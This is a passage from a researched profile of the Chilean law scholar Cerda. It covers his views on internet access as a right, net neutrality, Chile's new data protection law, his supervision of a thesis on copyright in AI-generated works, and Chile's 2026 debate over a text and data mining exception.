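Cerda wrote about access in *Giving megaphones to the disenfranchised*, an undated commentary carried by the Benton Institute, a US communications policy organisation. He describes a UN Human Rights Council resolution as recent. The Council adopted it on 1 July 2016, according to the Web Foundation's *The UN delivers a blueprint for online rights* (2016), so he probably wrote the piece in the second half of that year, while working for Ford.

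He starts from *The Irony of Free Speech*, a book by the Yale law professor Owen Fiss. On the usual view, free speech protects individuals from censorship, and a government respects it by doing nothing. Fiss thought it also has the social purpose of keeping public debate open and vigorous. If rich or powerful people drown out everyone else, the debate suffers even when no official has censored anyone. A government may then have to "hand out megaphones", or give people the resources to make themselves heard.

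Cerda sees the internet as, in many ways, that megaphone. He concludes that governments must not shut it down and must extend it, "whether in the Amazonian forest, rural Oaxaca, or urban Kibera". He adds that as more services move online, people increasingly need internet access to enjoy their economic, social and cultural rights too.

A common objection to Fiss is that a government that subsidises speech can favour its allies, for example when it funds newspapers or broadcasters. Subsidising internet access largely avoids this risk, because an official who connects a village does not decide what the villagers will say. Cerda therefore chose one of the safest applications of Fiss's idea, as long as the connection is neutral. If the subsidised service reached only approved sites, the government or the provider would again be choosing the speakers.

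Others object to calling internet access a human right at all. *Human Rights as Protections of a Minimally Decent Human Life* describes the worry that human rights lose their special moral force when people extend them to things that are merely useful, and notes that critics often give internet access as an example. Cerda's argument can withstand this objection because he mainly treats access as a means to rights that people already have. Lara (2015), in a paper on access for APC, points out that all human rights, not only internet access, require states to commit resources as well as to refrain from interference. The right to a fair trial, for instance, is worth little without courts, which are expensive.

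Cerda overstates what the UN resolution achieved. He writes that governments are now "required" to widen access, but Human Rights Council resolutions do not bind states the way treaties do. The resolution did have political weight. More than 70 states co-sponsored it, and the Council rejected attempts led by Russia and China to weaken it, according to ARTICLE 19's *UNHRC*.

He also says that election-day shutdowns in Uganda and Ghana prompted the resolution. DefendDefenders' *Reflections on the 32st session of the UN Human Rights Council* confirms the link to Uganda, which blocked social media in February and May 2016. Including Ghana looks like a mistake, since Ghana did not vote until December, five months after the resolution.

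### Personal data and Law 21.719

Cerda objected that ACTA would help copyright owners identify internet users. In the neutrality essay he raises a similar concern about access providers. A provider that wants to treat customers differently may have to identify them or their accounts and check what each is allowed to do online, which means processing information about their behaviour. A neutrality rule removes that reason for watching them. This protection is only partial, because a provider can treat all traffic equally and still record it, for instance to sell advertising. Data protection law has to limit the collection and use of those records.

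Cerda's work on data protection covers codes of conduct, online services in Latin America and supervision by a public authority. Under a code of conduct, an industry writes its own standards, while a public authority can investigate companies from outside. Outside investigation matters because people seldom find out that a company has misused their data, and the harm to each person is usually too small to justify a lawsuit. Cerda's experience with network neutrality gave him reason to doubt self-regulation. He notes that Chile's internet providers ignored complaints and made no attempt to adopt good practices before Congress intervened.

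Chile had no data protection authority when Congress approved a new Personal Data Protection Act, Law 21.719, in August 2024. According to Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors internet freedom, the law creates an independent agency and takes effect two years after publication. The official gazette published it in December 2024, so it was due to take effect in December 2026.

The agency provides the kind of public supervision that Cerda has studied. It also fits the preference he expressed in the neutrality essay for relying on a regulator rather than on individual constitutional claims. However, there is no evidence that his writing influenced the law.

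The new agency may also matter for trade, the subject of his 2024 conference talk. The European Union considers whether a country has an independent supervisor when it decides if personal data can flow there freely. EU approval of Chile's system would save time and legal costs for Chilean companies that handle European customers' records, but the agency will probably have to show first that it can enforce the law.

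## Teaching and work touching on artificial intelligence

Cerda teaches in the fields he writes about. The staff page of Universidad de Chile's law faculty describes him as a specialist in personal data protection, privacy, copyright and e-government (the use of digital technology by public bodies). He works in the university's Centre for Studies in Law, Technology and Society and was its director by April 2026.

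### Courses and reference books

The only courses the records link to Cerda are the recent short ones on data protection law and digital compliance. The staff page lists no course titles for him, but it does for Álvarez, who teaches undergraduates about copyright and privacy in relation to new technologies and teaches on the master's programme in law and technology. Cerda may well have taught similar courses since 2003.

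He has also written two reference books, "Cyber Law in Chile" and "Intellectual Property in Chile". The first is most likely the 196-page volume that the university's repository lists as *Chile. In international Encyclopaedia of Laws* (2014). That volume belongs to a series from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer that describes the law country by country. The title of the second book suggests that it comes from the same series.

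The 2014 edition appeared eight years before ChatGPT, so it can't cover the current disputes over training AI on protected works. A later edition of either book could discuss AI, but none has been found. The repository does not give access to the full text of the 2014 edition because Cerda has not authorised it.

### Direct evidence on AI

Cerda's clearest link to AI is his ANID profile, which describes his research as the regulation of the internet and digital technologies from a human rights perspective. It lists artificial intelligence as one of the issues, alongside data protection, digital copyright, cybercrime and domain names. The faculty page mentions AI in the entry for his colleague Danielle Zaror, who studies ethical principles for AI, but not in his.

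Cerda Silva's ANID profile lists AI among his subjects, but none of the 18 publications on it has AI in its title. The closest is probably a book chapter on how digital technologies challenge the collective management of copyright in Latin America, the system in which a society licenses works for many authors at once and distributes the royalties. The list may well be out of date, since none of its known dates is later than 2016.

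No signed article, interview, talk or testimony to Congress by Cerda on AI has turned up either. He may still have spoken about it, since talks and committee hearings are often hard to find online. His earlier case for wider copyright exceptions does not show his view on AI training, because it concerned schools, libraries and readers in poorer countries, not companies training commercial models.

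### A student's thesis on works made by AI

Cerda's name also appears in the repository's record of an undergraduate law thesis, *La existencia y titularidad de los derechos de propiedad intelectual sobre obras* (2025). The thesis is about whether intellectual property law should protect works created by AI, and who should own the rights.

Cerda was almost certainly the thesis adviser. His name appears on the citation line of the repository record, but the author and adviser fields are blank. In the same repository, the record for Murillo Parra's *Inteligencia artificial y necesidad de datos* (2025), a thesis on copyright and AI's need for data, has both fields filled in, and the name on its citation line is the adviser's, Santiago Schuster Vergara. Cerda also earned his first law degree in 1999, so he had no reason to write an undergraduate thesis in 2025.

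The conclusions are therefore the student's. The thesis starts with three examples that involve different amounts of human input: the image generator DALL-E, the automated artist Botto and the robot artist Ai-Da. The student proposes protecting AI-made works that have a minimum of creativity, but warns against extending protection too far. The student then considers possible owners, including the programmer, the user, both together, the AI system and the maker of the hardware. Chile has not yet had to settle such cases, so the student compares the law of developed countries and looks for proposals that would fit the Chilean system.

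Chilean copyright requires a human author, as Azuaje Pirela explains in *Inteligencia artificial y derecho de autor* (2025). The country's Supreme Court held in 2000 that an original work is a new creation that comes from its author's intelligence. The student's main proposal fits this rule if it means that a person must have contributed the minimum of creativity. If the output only has to look creative, Chile would have to change the law.

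Decisions abroad show how copyright law might treat works made with AI. The US Copyright Office refused to register a picture that Stephen Thaler said an AI system had made alone. For the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, it accepted the author's text and her arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images, which she had generated with the program Midjourney. In 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image made with AI assistance, because a person had selected and arranged the generated material. Mexico's Supreme Court ruled in August 2025 that works an AI generates autonomously are in the public domain.

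The AI system has the weakest claim to ownership, because it has no legal personality and so cannot hold rights. The hardware maker's claim is hardly better, for the same reason that a camera manufacturer does not own its customers' photographs. The user usually has the best claim, provided they made real creative choices.

Cerda dealt with AI and copyright as a teacher when he supervised this thesis. He may not share the student's conclusions, since advisers often pass work they disagree with.

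### The dispute over text and data mining

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large collections of text, images or sound, including to train AI systems. In April 2026 President José Antonio Kast's government proposed a copyright exception for it as part of a broad economic reform. The exception would have let anyone copy or adapt lawfully published works for statistical analysis without permission or payment, unless this was a disguised way of exploiting them.

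The finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, said that Chile could find a role in a changing economy and collect more revenue (Leiva, *Hacienda no incluye polémica norma que vulneraba el derecho de autor*, 2026). The music authors' society SCD (2026) objected that copyright depends on the owner's express authorisation. According to the press association ANP (2026), deputies had already rejected a narrower version that covered only non-profit research and let authors opt out.

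The Chamber of Deputies rejected the new exception on 20 May by 104 votes to 43, according to EU SEE's *Provision in Kast's sweeping reform bill*. Quiroz promised to try again in the Senate, but the government left the exception out of its July amendments. A July column in Semanario Local (2026) mentioned plans for another attempt with an opt-out, which would still leave authors to police the use of their work. Kast signed the reform in October, apparently without the exception, and none appears to be in force.

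In November, a Senate committee unanimously approved in principle a separate bill that would regulate AI systems according to their risk, as CNN Chile reported in *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026).
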